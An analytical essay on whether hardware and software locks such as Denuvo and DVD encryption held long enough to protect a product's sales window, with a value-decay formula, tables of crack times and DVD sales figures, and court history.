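# Judging hardware restrictions by whether they last through the commercial window

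## What it means for a restriction to last long enough

Many electronic products have technical restrictions on what their owners can do with them. A games console starts only software that its maker has approved, a film disc plays only on licensed players, and some printers reject another company's ink. Customers have spent some four decades removing such restrictions, and they usually succeed eventually. Companies still build them, partly because a restriction does not have to last forever. A new game or film earns most of its money soon after release, so a restriction that attackers break a year later may already have served its purpose.

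That reasoning is plausible, but it is also very convenient for a company whose lock has just failed, so it needs checking against cases. Six offer a good test: Denuvo (a protection system for PC games), the DVD, the Blu-ray disc, the earlier generations of game consoles, Microsoft's Xbox One, and the limiter Nvidia used to try to make its graphics cards unattractive to cryptocurrency miners. The comparison covers what each vendor promised, when somebody publicly broke the lock, and how much of the valuable period had passed by then. It also bears on AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, because there are now proposals to build limits on location or use into them.

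### Why owners attack devices they hold

A hardware restriction is a technical limit, enforced by or tied to a device, on what the owner can do with that device or with content played on it. The term overlaps with digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits the copying or use of films, games and other digital works. The encryption on a film disc is both, but a limit on what a graphics card may compute is a hardware restriction that has nothing to do with copying.

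Such locks are hard to keep secure because the attacker has the device at home. In *Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier compared this to keeping valuables in a safe that belongs to someone untrustworthy, who can carry it off and try any tool on it. One successful attack is often enough. In what Schneier calls a class break, an expert works out the method once and puts it into software or a cheap device that everyone who owns the same product can use. The lock therefore has to withstand the best attacker anywhere, however unskilled the average customer is.

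A lock attracts attackers because of what it withholds. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) contrasts two uses of the same kind of chip card. Someone who hacks the SIM card in their own phone gains only the ability to charge calls to their own account, and for years few people tried. But in 1993 a satellite broadcaster encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British satellites. No legal subscription was available in Germany, and many computer science students started looking for flaws in the cards. Other attackers include makers of compatible ink cartridges who want to sell ink, academics who want publications, and pirates who want to sell forged cards.

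Engineers who protect software against the person holding the machine do not expect to prevent every attack. In *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as delaying attacks and making them unprofitable. Because vendors have to know how much delay is enough, the researchers want them to model how the value of what they are protecting changes over time, including the period in which an attack on it is worth anything.

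### What counts as a public break

A public break is the first publicly known method that lets people other than its finder defeat a restriction. The Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985, for example, had a chip that kept resetting the console unless it found a matching chip in the game cartridge. According to Prado's *Breaking the console* (2026), Atari's publishing arm Tengen reverse-engineered the chip and used a clone of it to sell its own unlicensed cartridges. This defeated the lock for only one company. Hobbyists separately found a modification that stopped the console from checking at all, and this was the public break because any owner could copy it.

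Some breaks are only partial. Researchers published several ways to run unapproved software on Sony's PlayStation 4, but Sony could close many of them with updates, so what an owner could do depended on the console's software version. By contrast, in 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch, which was released in 2017. Nintendo could not change that code on consoles already sold, and only later hardware fixed the flaw. Both cases belong in a history of console security, but giving them equal weight would be misleading.

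A break can also be partial because it takes more computing power than most people have. Analogue pay-television systems of the early 1990s scrambled the picture by cutting each line in two and swapping the halves. In 1995 Markus Kuhn showed how to reconstruct the picture without a key, according to Anderson's companion chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020), but doing it in real time took a university supercomputer. A PC could do it by 2000, which is the date that matters for an ordinary viewer.

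The time to break is the time from a product's release to its public break. It can overstate how long the lock was sound, since finders sometimes keep a method secret. CITP's *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy about the encryption on high-definition film discs, explained one reason. Attackers who expect the industry to revoke a compromised key will publish just less than would provoke revocation. The public date is still the right one for judging commercial damage, because a method that nobody else can use costs the seller little.

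### Three clocks and a window

The time a lock takes to break, the time its product stays on sale, and the time people keep using the product can differ by years, though discussions of whether a lock lasted tend to conflate them. Pay-television companies designed their systems around this difference. *Copyright and DRM* describes how they put the expensive descrambling circuits in a set-top box with a long product life and the secrets in a cheap smartcard that they could replace after a hack. Pirates were typically selling clones of a new card within months. The operators did not want to reissue cards more than once a year, because each round cost several dollars per subscriber and subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month. A household could therefore keep the same box for years while pirates broke one card after another, so no single figure for how long the system lasted would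 describe both the box and the cards.

None of the three clocks measures the commercial window, which is the period after release in which the seller earns most of the revenue that the restriction protects. The length of the window depends on which revenue that is. Console makers often sell the machine cheaply and recover the subsidy from later sales of games, so a console's lock mainly protects game revenue, which can keep growing after console sales have peaked. A film disc has a shorter window than the disc format it belongs to. Counting the wrong product or the wrong revenue can make an estimate of the window wrong by years.

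### How much value a lock saves before it breaks

Another post in CITP's *AACS* series defines the protectable value as the revenue film studios would earn if nobody could defeat the lock, minus what they would earn if the lock had no effect. For each disc, this value is highest at release and then declines exponentially with a time constant L.

Write V for the total protectable value of one product. Exponential decline means that the value arrives at the rate (V/L) · exp(−t/L), where t is the time since release. Adding this up from release to a break at time T, and dividing by V, gives the share of value protected:

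share protected = 1 − exp(−T/L)

L is the value decay time, after which about 63% of the value has been earned and about 37% is still to come. For a game with an L of 4 weeks, a lock that breaks after 1 week has protected about 22% of the value, compared with 63% if it breaks after 4 weeks and 95% after 12 weeks. Half the value is earned after 0.69 L, or a little under three weeks for this game, and 90% after 2.3 L, or just over nine weeks. The commercial window therefore has no natural end, and anyone who specifies one should say what share of the value they mean by "most".

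Four weeks is a fair figure for illustration. It roughly fits William Volckmann's estimates for PC games. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that he put the revenue loss at 20% for a crack in release week, 5% at six weeks and almost none at twelve. For other products L is much less certain, and the answer depends heavily on it. CITP had no good data on film discs and guessed that L would be months. A reader replied that no title on a chart of the ten best-selling DVDs had been on it for more than five weeks, and suggested three weeks or even two. Another thought films sold for considerably longer, perhaps until they reached television. The table shows how such a disagreement changes the result.

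| Value decay time L | Break after 1 week | Break after 4 weeks | Break after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 39% | 86% | over 99% |
| 4 weeks | 22% | 63% | 95% |
| 12 weeks | 8% | 28% | 63% |

A lock that fell after four weeks did very well or rather badly, depending on a number that nobody in that discussion could measure.

The formula also assumes that revenue peaks at release, which fits a heavily advertised game but not a new disc format or console, whose audience builds up over years. Suppose that protectable revenue is flat for five years and then stops. A lock broken after one year saves 20% of that revenue, but the exponential formula with an L of one year would put the figure at 63%. Where sales rise before they fall, adding up the revenue before and after the break makes more sense than using the formula.

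The formula 1 − exp(−T/L) also treats the break as single, complete and immediate. Where the industry can replace the broken keys, as with Blu-ray, attackers have to start again with each new film, which changes the calculation. People also don't all switch to pirated copies on the day a method appears. One reader objected to CITP that studios plainly still valued the DVD's lock long after anyone could defeat it, because watching an unlicensed copy took more trouble than most people would go to. Similarly, *Copyright and DRM* reports that in mid-1995, when forged cards were openly sold by mail order from Dublin, the main British satellite broadcaster was losing 5% of its revenue to them. The formula therefore probably understates what a lock is worth when using the break remains a nuisance, because it gives the share of value earned before the break and assigns nothing to the period after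 it.

### Why good sales do not show that a lock worked

Protectable value is a difference between two revenues, so it cannot be measured from total sales alone. For example, Hollywood at first refused to release films for home viewing, then adopted Macrovision, which disturbed the recording circuits of home video recorders but was easy to defeat. Yet by 2000, according to *Copyright and DRM*, prerecorded cassettes brought in most of the income of companies like Disney. Buyers wanted the films, children wanted the same boxed collection as their friends, and forgeries needed convincing packaging. Judging Macrovision by cassette revenue alone would therefore overstate its effect.

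The difference can even be negative. CITP's researchers could not play their own high-definition discs on their computers, because the computers' video cards did not meet the encryption system's rules. If a lock keeps out enough paying customers, it costs the seller more than it saves, and the loss grows the longer the lock goes unbroken. CITP sets this possibility aside by assuming that a rational studio would not use such a lock, though several of its readers doubted that studios were that rational.

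A product can therefore do well despite a broken lock for at least two reasons. The lock may have held through the commercial window, or it may never have mattered much. Telling which explanation is right requires comparing the product with similar ones that had no lock or lost it sooner, and such comparisons are rare.

### A criterion set beforehand and an excuse made afterwards

It is reasonable to build a restriction that will only hold for a limited time. A reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that the trade rates safes by how many minutes a skilled safecracker needs to get in. Basile and colleagues would have software vendors write down comparable requirements. Some are absolute, such as a master key that must never leak. Others have a time limit, such as a live broadcast key that must stay secret for five minutes. Others are economic, such as a requirement that running many unlicensed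 copies undetected cost more than paying for the licences. If a vendor writes down any of these before release, people can later check whether the product met it.

An excuse is different because the vendor makes it after learning when the lock broke. The lock that broke after four weeks failed a vendor who had asked for three months of protection, but a vendor who had named no period could claim that only the first month ever mattered. Whatever T turns out to be, the lock outlasted some shorter window, and a vendor who knows T can easily find one.

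The later statement may still be true. If sales records show that most of the protectable revenue arrived in the first month, the lock protected most of the value, whatever anyone had said about it. Every case therefore needs two verdicts, one on whether the lock met a target the vendor stated in advance and one on how much of the value it covered. The two verdicts can differ. A vendor that advertises an unbreakable lock has broken its promise on the day of the first public break, even if it has already collected 95% of the revenue.

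*Copyright and DRM* concludes that the scrambling in those analogue television systems "lasted (just) long enough". The dates support this, because PCs became able to carry out the attack in about 2000 and the major operators in developed countries moved to digital systems in the early 2000s. But the conclusion is an outsider's judgement made in hindsight, and it does not show that the operators had planned for the scrambling to last about a decade.

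Outsiders often cannot find out whether a vendor had set a target before its protection was broken. Basile and colleagues worked with three protection companies on a European research project, and many of the documents that recorded the companies' requirements remain confidential. They also report that there is no accepted way to measure how long a given protection will delay an attacker, and that vendors' contracts often forbid customers from analysing the protected code. A company may therefore have had a sensible target that it never published, or no target at all. Without a dated statement from before the break, an outsider can estimate the share of value protected but has no grounds for saying that the vendor met its target.

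## Denuvo: protecting the first weeks of a game's sales

Denuvo is software that ties a copy of a PC game to a particular computer. It is at most a borderline hardware restriction, since it has no chip of its own and runs on any ordinary PC. The Austrian company of the same name launched it in 2014, and the digital security firm Irdeto bought the company in January 2018. Denuvo belongs in this comparison because its makers have said they aim only to protect the first weeks of sales, and an economist has estimated what those weeks are worth.

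Denuvo works on top of a game's existing DRM, such as the licence check of the online store Steam. Pirates have general tools that strip ordinary DRM from a game with no manual effort, as Denuvo's sales director Elmar Fischer explained in GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo*. Denuvo makes the program itself hard to analyse and alter, so for most of Denuvo's history, crackers (people who remove a game's protection and share the result) had to work through each new game by hand. This work caused a delay that varied from game to game, and a crack for one game left the others protected.

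### What Denuvo promised, and when

Denuvo had an excellent reputation at the start of 2016. The Chinese cracking forum 3DM predicted that there might be no pirated PC games in two years. In August, a cracked copy of *Rise of the Tomb Raider* appeared 193 days after the game's release, and the protection on *Inside*, a smaller game, lasted only six weeks. Denuvo's sales and marketing director, Thomas Goebl, responded in MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy* that unbreakable protection did not exist and that Denuvo always told its clients so. He said the aim was an initial period in which pirates had no working copy.

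The statement came too late to count as a target for those two games. Goebl may well have said the same to clients beforehand, but outsiders cannot check private sales talks. For every later game, the statement was already public. The target proved hard to meet in 2017, when crackers needed less than a week each for *Resident Evil 7*, *Rime* and *Tekken 7*. After *Rime* was cracked in five days, chief executive Reinhard Blaukovitsch insisted in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Denuvo* (2017) that the company had never called its product uncrackable. He said the goal was still to secure the initial sales window and to delay cracks of later updates.

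Blaukovitsch also said that more than 40% of the games that had used Denuvo since November 2016, a little over half a year earlier, were still uncracked, and that the cracked ones had lasted more than 50 days on average. Both numbers are hard to interpret. Some of the uncracked games had presumably just come out, so crackers had had little time to work on them, and the average leaves out the games that were holding up best.

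Denuvo did worse that autumn, when crackers broke *Total War: Warhammer 2* and the year's *FIFA* game within hours of release, and *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* within a day. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *After a rough few years, anti-tamper specialist Denuvo says things are back* (2018), Fischer conceded that Denuvo had been through "a rough couple of months". He repeated the aim and said the window could be two months or two weeks, depending on the publisher. As evidence of recovery, he pointed to *Monster Hunter World*, which was still uncracked when the article appeared, 22 days after launch.

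All three executives were therefore explaining recent failures when they described the goal. But they all described the same goal, and Goebl did so before the worst cracks. By that standard the autumn games failed, because a crack within hours leaves no protected period. Fischer's range is much harder to apply, because publishers do not normally announce their target. *Inside* lasted six weeks, which would have satisfied a publisher who wanted two weeks but disappointed one who wanted two months.

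Sources sometimes disagree even about when a game was cracked. GamesIndustry.biz says *Rise of the Tomb Raider* was cracked in less than three weeks, which would put it inside Fischer's range. MCV, writing much closer to the event, counted 193 days, and PCGamesInsider.biz gave the same figure a year later, so the longer time is almost certainly right.

### What an early crack costs

Neither Fischer nor Lucas Catranis, Irdeto's director of piracy and cybercrime management, could give GamesIndustry.biz figures for how much money the delay saved. Fischer said anyone can see that people are downloading pirated copies, and that revenue would rise dramatically if even a small percentage of them paid. He admitted that it was "really tough to tell" how many would.

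Any estimate of the sales lost to piracy depends on the percentage of downloaders who would otherwise have bought the game, which download counts don't measure. Suppose a game sells a million copies while pirates download another million. Piracy has halved the game's sales if every download is a lost sale, but has reduced them by a little under 5% if only one downloader in twenty would have bought it.

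William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, avoided the problem by comparing games with one another. His study, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Weekly sales figures are rarely public, so according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he used the number of new Steam reviews and the average number of players as substitutes, and restricted the analysis to single-player games. He compared cracked games with similar games whose protection was still intact.

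This comparison works only if crackers do not choose games that would have sold differently anyway. If they cracked the biggest hits first, a cracked game might outsell an uncracked one and piracy would look harmless. Volckmann looked for characteristics that predicted a quick crack and found none. Price and user ratings made no difference, according to heise's *Games*, and neither did popularity, genre or gameplay, according to TechSpot. Volckmann therefore treated the timing of cracks as random, so he could attribute the gap in sales to the crack.

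This comparison produced the losses quoted earlier from WN Hub, which fall from about 20% of revenue for a crack in release week to almost nothing for one at twelve weeks. Press accounts disagree about what Volckmann's overall figure of 15% measures. TechSpot describes it as the average share of total revenue that Denuvo protected across the sample, while heise reports it as the mean loss over the first twelve weeks after release, with a median of 20%.

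This is much better evidence than a count of downloads, but the 20% estimate for a release-week crack is its least certain number. Few of the games were cracked very early, so the estimate partly extrapolates from games cracked later. A publisher worried about the first weekend therefore has the least data to go on.

The substitutes for sales add further uncertainty. Review counts track revenue only if the share of buyers who write reviews stays roughly constant as a game ages, and a copy sold at a discount in the third month brings in less than one sold at launch. The assumption of random timing also has a limit. TechSpot says timing looked random among games that interested cracking groups, but a game that nobody tried to crack may differ from the rest in ways that price and ratings do not capture.

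Finally, every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can show what a publisher loses when the protection fails but not how many customers stayed away because of Denuvo. Some customers do stay away, though nobody seems to know how many. RSM's *Studie*, from the Rotterdam School of Management, refers to research at the school suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. The 20% is therefore a gross benefit, from which a publisher would have to subtract Denuvo's fee and the sales it drives away.

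### A value decay time of about four weeks

Volckmann's results also support using four weeks for L, the value decay time, in the earlier examples. The following arithmetic is a rough inference from his published percentages and does not come from his study.

Under the exponential decline described earlier, a crack at time T costs the value still to come:

loss(T) = loss(0) · exp(−T/L)

The loss falls by a factor of four, from 20% for a crack in release week to 5% for a crack at six weeks. The two cracks are five or six weeks apart, depending on whether the first comes at the end of release week or on the first day. Dividing that gap by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, gives an L of 3.6 to 4.3 weeks, or roughly four. With an L of four weeks, the predicted loss from a crack at twelve weeks is 1%, which agrees with Volckmann's "almost nothing".

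The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the true loss at six weeks were 8%, L would be about six weeks, and if it were 3%, L would be about three. Starting from 15% instead of 20% gives an L of about five. The evidence reasonably supports a range of three to six weeks for an average game. A game that sells steadily for a year would have a longer L.

A game that would have earned $50 million with its protection intact loses about $10 million if crackers break that protection in release week, $2.5 million if they take six weeks, and about $0.5 million if they take twelve. Even uncrackable protection therefore protects only a fifth of this game's revenue, because the other $40 million comes from people who would have paid anyway.

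With an L of four weeks, a lock that lasts two months, the top of Fischer's range, protects nearly 90% of the protectable value, but one that lasts two weeks, the bottom of the range, protects only 39%. For two weeks to cover 90%, L would have to be about six days. Some heavily promoted games may sell that quickly. For an average game, a publisher who counts two weeks as success accepts losing most of what Denuvo could have saved.

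Blaukovitsch's average also looks less impressive because an average time to break usually overstates how much value the protection preserves. A game that goes uncracked for 50 days keeps 83% of its protectable value. Two equally valuable games that last 5 and 95 days also average 50 days, but they keep 16% and 97%, or about 56% between them, because the very early crack does far more damage than the very late one can make up for.

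### Bypasses that arrive within hours

How long Denuvo lasted depended on who was attacking it as well as on how good it was. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers took about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. They released same-day cracks in 2017, but needed weeks or months per game after Denuvo added another layer of protection around 2018. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were working on cracking it, one after the other, and the vast majority of games stayed uncracked. That was an excellent result for publishers, but it depended partly on a shortage of skilled attackers, which Denuvo could not control.

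It ended in December 2025, when a group called MKDev published a new approach, demonstrated on *Persona 5 Royal*. The approach uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and is normally used to run several virtual computers on one machine. Here it intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false results, so Denuvo keeps running in the game but treats the copy as legitimate.

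Other groups soon applied the idea to new releases. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted one hour in early 2026, and pirated copies of *Crimson Desert* were circulating on the day it launched. In April DSOGaming reported a bypass for *Pragmata* the day before the game came out. At one point the main group, DenuvOwO, was releasing tens of bypasses a day, according to TechSpot, many of them for older games that had never been cracked. This is close to what Schneier calls a class break. Attackers still had to do some work on each game, but most of the labour that had delayed them was gone.

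A bypass differs from a full crack, which removes or disables Denuvo in the game's own code. To use a bypass, players must switch off several Windows security features and give a hacker-made program deeper control of the PC than Windows itself has. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* notes that even the people who built and distributed the bypasses warned about the risk. Some well-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses, and agreed only after the developers removed one of the more alarming requirements.

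Players who do not want to take that risk can wait for a full crack. Full cracks have also become faster, though they still take weeks. A cracker known as voices38 produced most of them, and Outlook Respawn reports that the full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* took just over a month. The game therefore has two break dates, one for the bypass and one for the full crack. The bypass meets the definition of a public break because other people could use it to play without paying, and by that date Denuvo had protected almost none of the game's value. If the risk had deterred every potential buyer from using the bypass, the date of the full crack would count instead, and Denuvo would have protected about two thirds of the value.

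The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured it. Volckmann's sample ends in 2022, before the bypasses existed, and his 20% estimate is for cracks that any pirate could use without weakening their own computer's security. Applying it unchanged to a bypass would probably overstate the loss.

### Irdeto's countermeasures

In spring 2026, Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, said the company was already working on a response, in a statement quoted in The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken*. Irdeto promised that the new version would not slow games down or reach deeper into the operating system. The second promise limits Irdeto's options, because the bypass works from a level that ordinary programs cannot inspect. An early sign of progress was *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, which TechSpot says stayed protected for a few days instead of a few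 hours.

A clearer example came with *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, released on 6 October 2026. Unlike most of the year's releases with Denuvo, it had no working bypass at launch, according to the Russian games site PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars*. *Korsan oyunlara darbe*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reported that about 60 games benefited from the new version of Denuvo. It also noted that Irdeto had made no official statement, so people following the matter had only inferred that the new version caused the delay in bypassing the game.

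The improvement lasted about three weeks. By 29 October, a group called ARTIFACT had released bypasses for *Galactic Racer* and *Planet Zoo 2*, both of which used the updated protection, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars*. Voices38 released a full crack of *Galactic Racer* around 12 November, according to PlayGround.ru's *Voices38 взломал STAR WARS*. These dates come from a single outlet, but they fit a wider pattern of quick cracks. Voices38 also cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release, by which time the game had sold over 4 million copies, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. That total includes console sales, which the PC crack did not affect.

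Three weeks is within Fischer's range, and for a publisher it is far better than an hour. It is less clear that the new software was the only reason, because Irdeto had also gone to court. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that Denuvo sued voices38 in California on 14 September 2026 for defeating its protection on 26 games. DenuvOwO then reportedly disbanded, and Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* cites a source who thought the lawsuit was the likely reason. *Galactic Racer* therefore came out just after the most productive bypass group had stopped work. Its three weeks may have been due partly to better protection and partly to a temporary lack of attackers, much as in 2020–2025.

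The lawsuit did not stop voices38, whom Denuvo had not managed to identify. In October, Denuvo asked the court for permission to demand account details from Discord, Valve and Reddit, according to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*. Valve and Reddit had declined to provide them without a legal order, and Discord had not replied.

The table applies the three values of L to some of these games. It counts a bypass as equal in damage to a full crack, so the bypass rows show the worst case for Denuvo.

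| Game | Break | Time to break | Share protected, L = 3 weeks | L = 4 weeks | L = 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* (2016) | Full crack | 193 days | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| *Inside* (2016) | Full crack | 6 weeks | 86% | 78% | 63% |
| *Rime* (2017) | Full crack | 5 days | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| *Assassin's Creed Origins* (2017) | Full crack | 3 months | 99% | 96% | 89% |
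| *Resident Evil Requiem* (2026) | Bypass | 1 hour | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* (2026) | Full crack | about 4.5 weeks | 78% | 68% | 53% |
| *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* (2026) | Bypass | about 23 days | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* (2026) | Full crack | about 37 days | 83% | 73% | 59% |

Uncertainty about L affects the middle rows considerably, but it makes no difference for games whose protection lasted half a year or only an hour. For *Requiem*, the choice between bypass and full crack matters much more than the choice of L.

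### Publishers that remove the lock themselves

Many publishers remove Denuvo from a game once the launch period is over. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have done so months after release, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware lists *Monster Hunter World*, *Resident Evil Village* and *NieR: Automata* among the games that lost it some time after launch, and *Doom Eternal* and *Devil May Cry 5* among those that lost it on or around release day.

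These removals suggest that publishers think in terms of a window, but publishers also had other reasons for them. Often a cracked or unprotected copy was already circulating, or customers were complaining, so the publisher was giving up on a lock that had failed or become a nuisance. Cost may also be a reason, since some reports describe monthly or per-activation charges that stop when the publisher removes the software.

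Fischer told PCGamesInsider.biz in 2018 that Denuvo had moved to a new business model in which the publisher pays for a set period and the protection ends with the licence. A publisher that signs such a contract before launch has chosen in advance how long to protect the game, but the terms are private.

Denuvo's drawbacks do not shrink as a game's sales decline. Players have long complained that it slows games down, which the company denies. Tom's Hardware reported that when the group RUNE removed it from *Assassin's Creed Mirage* in September 2026, average frame rates rose by 15% and minimum frame rates by 76% in a test on one powerful PC. A single test of a pirated copy proves little about other games, but it shows why the complaints persist. Games with Denuvo also need to contact its servers periodically, so a game that still has the software when the servers close may stop working. The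 Mac version of *Metal Gear Rising: Revengeance*, which used another company's DRM, became unplayable in a similar way after its developer left the games business and the server that checked licences shut down.

Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo beyond three months, and the estimate of L supports him. After twelve weeks, the revenue Denuvo could still protect is only about 1% of an average game's total. If keeping Denuvo loses more than that in sales to late buyers, or costs more than that in fees, the publisher is better off without it, even if nobody has cracked the game.

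## DVD: a lock broken before the format's best years

Film studios adopted one encryption system for the DVD in 1996, used it on all or most of the films they released, and had to keep it for as long as their customers kept their players. A game publisher, by contrast, can put a newer version of Denuvo in its next game if the current one fails. About two and a half years after DVDs went on sale in the United States, anyone with a Windows PC could defeat their encryption, and DVD sales then grew for another seven years.

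### Keys that could not be changed

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba presented to the studios, encrypted the film on the disc so that only a device with a valid key could play it. Manufacturers obtained keys by signing a licence, and hundreds did so, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the U.S. District Court's judgment in the studios' main lawsuit over the break. The licence cost only an administrative fee, but it required manufacturers to guard the keys and to build machines that played films without copying them. Each disc carried 409 encrypted copies of its own key, and a player used its built-in key to unlock one of them. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave the matching copy off future discs, but then honest customers whose players used that key could not watch new films either. If all the keys leaked, the studios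 would have to either accept the leak or make discs that no existing player could read.

All the keys leaked in the autumn of 1999. In late September Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online worked out the algorithm and keys from a licensed player. Sound & Vision's *Judge Says "No" to DVD Copy Control Association* traced the leak to Xing Technology, which had left its keys exposed. The break became public in October, when Johansen posted DeCSS, a free program that decrypted a film and saved it to a hard drive. In November the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that the cipher was weak enough for outsiders to calculate every other player key, so withdrawing Xing's would have achieved nothing.

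Johansen told the U.S. District Court (2000) that he and his partners had wanted a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that had none. The judge was not convinced and noted that DeCSS ran only on Windows.

The studios kept the old lock, although replacing it would never again have affected as few player owners as in autumn 1999. Americans had bought about 3.1 million DVD players by the end of that September, compared with nearly 200 million by the end of 2006. But those first buyers were the format's keenest customers, and players had still cost $504 on average in July 1998, according to Jon Peddie Research (2003).

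### About 99% of the revenue came after the break

The table's figures through 2006 come from *DEG Year-End 2006 Home Entertainment Sales Update* (2007) by Digital Entertainment Group, the home entertainment industry's trade group. The group's later figures appeared in MovieWeb's *DVD business not down as much as expected* and in the trade magazine TWICE.

| Year | Discs shipped in North America (millions) | US spending on DVD purchases ($ billion) |
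|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 5.5 | not given |
| 1998 | 25.1 | not given |
| 1999 (break in October) | 98.0 | 0.7 |
| 2000 | 182.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 364.4 | 5.4 |
| 2002 | 685.0 | 8.7 |
| 2003 | 1,023.3 | 11.6 |
| 2004 | 1,518.3 | 15.5 |
| 2005 | 1,656.9 | 16.3 |
| 2006 | 1,656.6 | 16.6 |
| 2007 | not given | 16.0 |
| 2008 | not given | 14.5 |

Spending peaked in 2006, according to these figures. Dark Horizons' *Disc Sales Slump Hard As SVOD Explodes*, which relays a CNBC report, puts the peak in 2005. The peak therefore came six or seven years after DeCSS.

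Factories had shipped 84.6 million discs by the end of September 1999, according to the quarterly figures behind the table. That is 1.2% of the 7.2 billion shipped by the end of 2006.

Revenue is harder to divide because estimates for 1999 disagree. The trade group's figure is $0.7 billion, but Widescreen Review quoted $1.5 billion from the analysts Adams Media Research. With 98 million discs that year, those totals work out to about $7 and $15 per disc. At these prices, the discs shipped before the break brought in between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion. Purchases from launch to the end of 2008 total roughly $108 billion, so between 0.6% and 1.2% of that revenue came before the break. Including rentals would lower that share, because they grew later than sales did.

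If the value decay time were two and a half years, the exponential formula would put the share of value CSS protected at 63%, but the formula does not suit a new disc format.

The lock does no better when judged film by film. A film that came out on disc in early 1998 had probably earned most of its DVD money before DeCSS appeared, but the time to break was zero for any film released after October 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Home entertainment market shrinking slower as Blu-ray and digital make up for* (2011), *Avatar* was the bestselling disc of 2010, with 15.3 million copies sold in the US and Canada, 5 million of them Blu-rays. The other 10 million or so were DVDs, whose lock had been useless against a determined copier for a decade.

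CSS probably looks worse when judged by the value it could protect rather than by total revenue. Few people could have shared a film online in 1998 even without it, so it had little to protect in the years when it worked.

### What the studios wanted from the lock

According to the court, the studios were originally worried that people could copy digital files repeatedly without losing quality, unlike videotapes. Serious talks about a joint response began in late 1995 or early 1996, and the studios pursued both new legislation and a technical lock from the start. They wanted to stop copying, and the court's account of the talks mentions no period after which they would have accepted copying. That account relies on testimony from 2000, when the studios were already suing, so it is weaker evidence than a document from 1996 would be. But the licence terms, which banned all copying, are consistent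 with it.

After the break, the studios talked mainly about future losses. They argued that they would have to tolerate more piracy or pay for a replacement system, that DeCSS threatened their income from sales and rentals, and that it could hold back new businesses such as video on demand. They would have had little reason to argue this if they thought two and a half years of protection was enough, although seeking an injunction also gave them a reason to make the damage sound severe.

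CSS fell far short of the aim the studios described, but it could have met a more modest one. In a law journal article, *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, Seltzer (2010) imagines a film mogul who wants copy protection to "keep honest people honest". CSS could have kept doing that long after 1999, because many owners of a DVD player would never have looked for a decryption program, though hardly any lock could fail that standard.

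### Why people went on buying

Copying a film from DVD and sending it over the internet was slow in 2000. The studios' own expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt a disc, and the resulting file took up at least 4.3 gigabytes. He could shrink it to about 650 megabytes with little loss of quality, but matching the sound to the picture again took him another 10 to 20 hours. Downloading the smaller file over a home modem at its full rated speed would still have taken about 26 hours, and the full-size version would have taken a week. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of any particular person decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet.

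This explains 2000 well but 2006 poorly. Only one person has to do the tedious work on each film, and everyone else can download the result. Connections also became much faster, as the judge expected when he predicted that the studios' injury would multiply. Yet annual spending on DVDs rose almost ninefold between 2000 and 2006.

The law against breaking the lock held up after the lock itself had failed. Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in October 1998, a year before DeCSS. The act prohibits both breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. Criminal penalties for repeat offenders reached $1 million or ten years in prison, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002). The studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* in January 2000 for posting DeCSS, obtained an injunction within days, and won at trial in August.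 An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki.

The defendants had argued that CSS was too weak a cipher to "effectively" control access, as the act required. The judge replied that the act covered CSS "whether or not it is a strong means of protection". He reasoned that a lock would otherwise lose its legal protection as soon as somebody broke it. CSS could therefore remain a legal barrier even if it failed completely as a technical one. Congress had similarly required makers of VHS recorders to build machines that responded to Macrovision.

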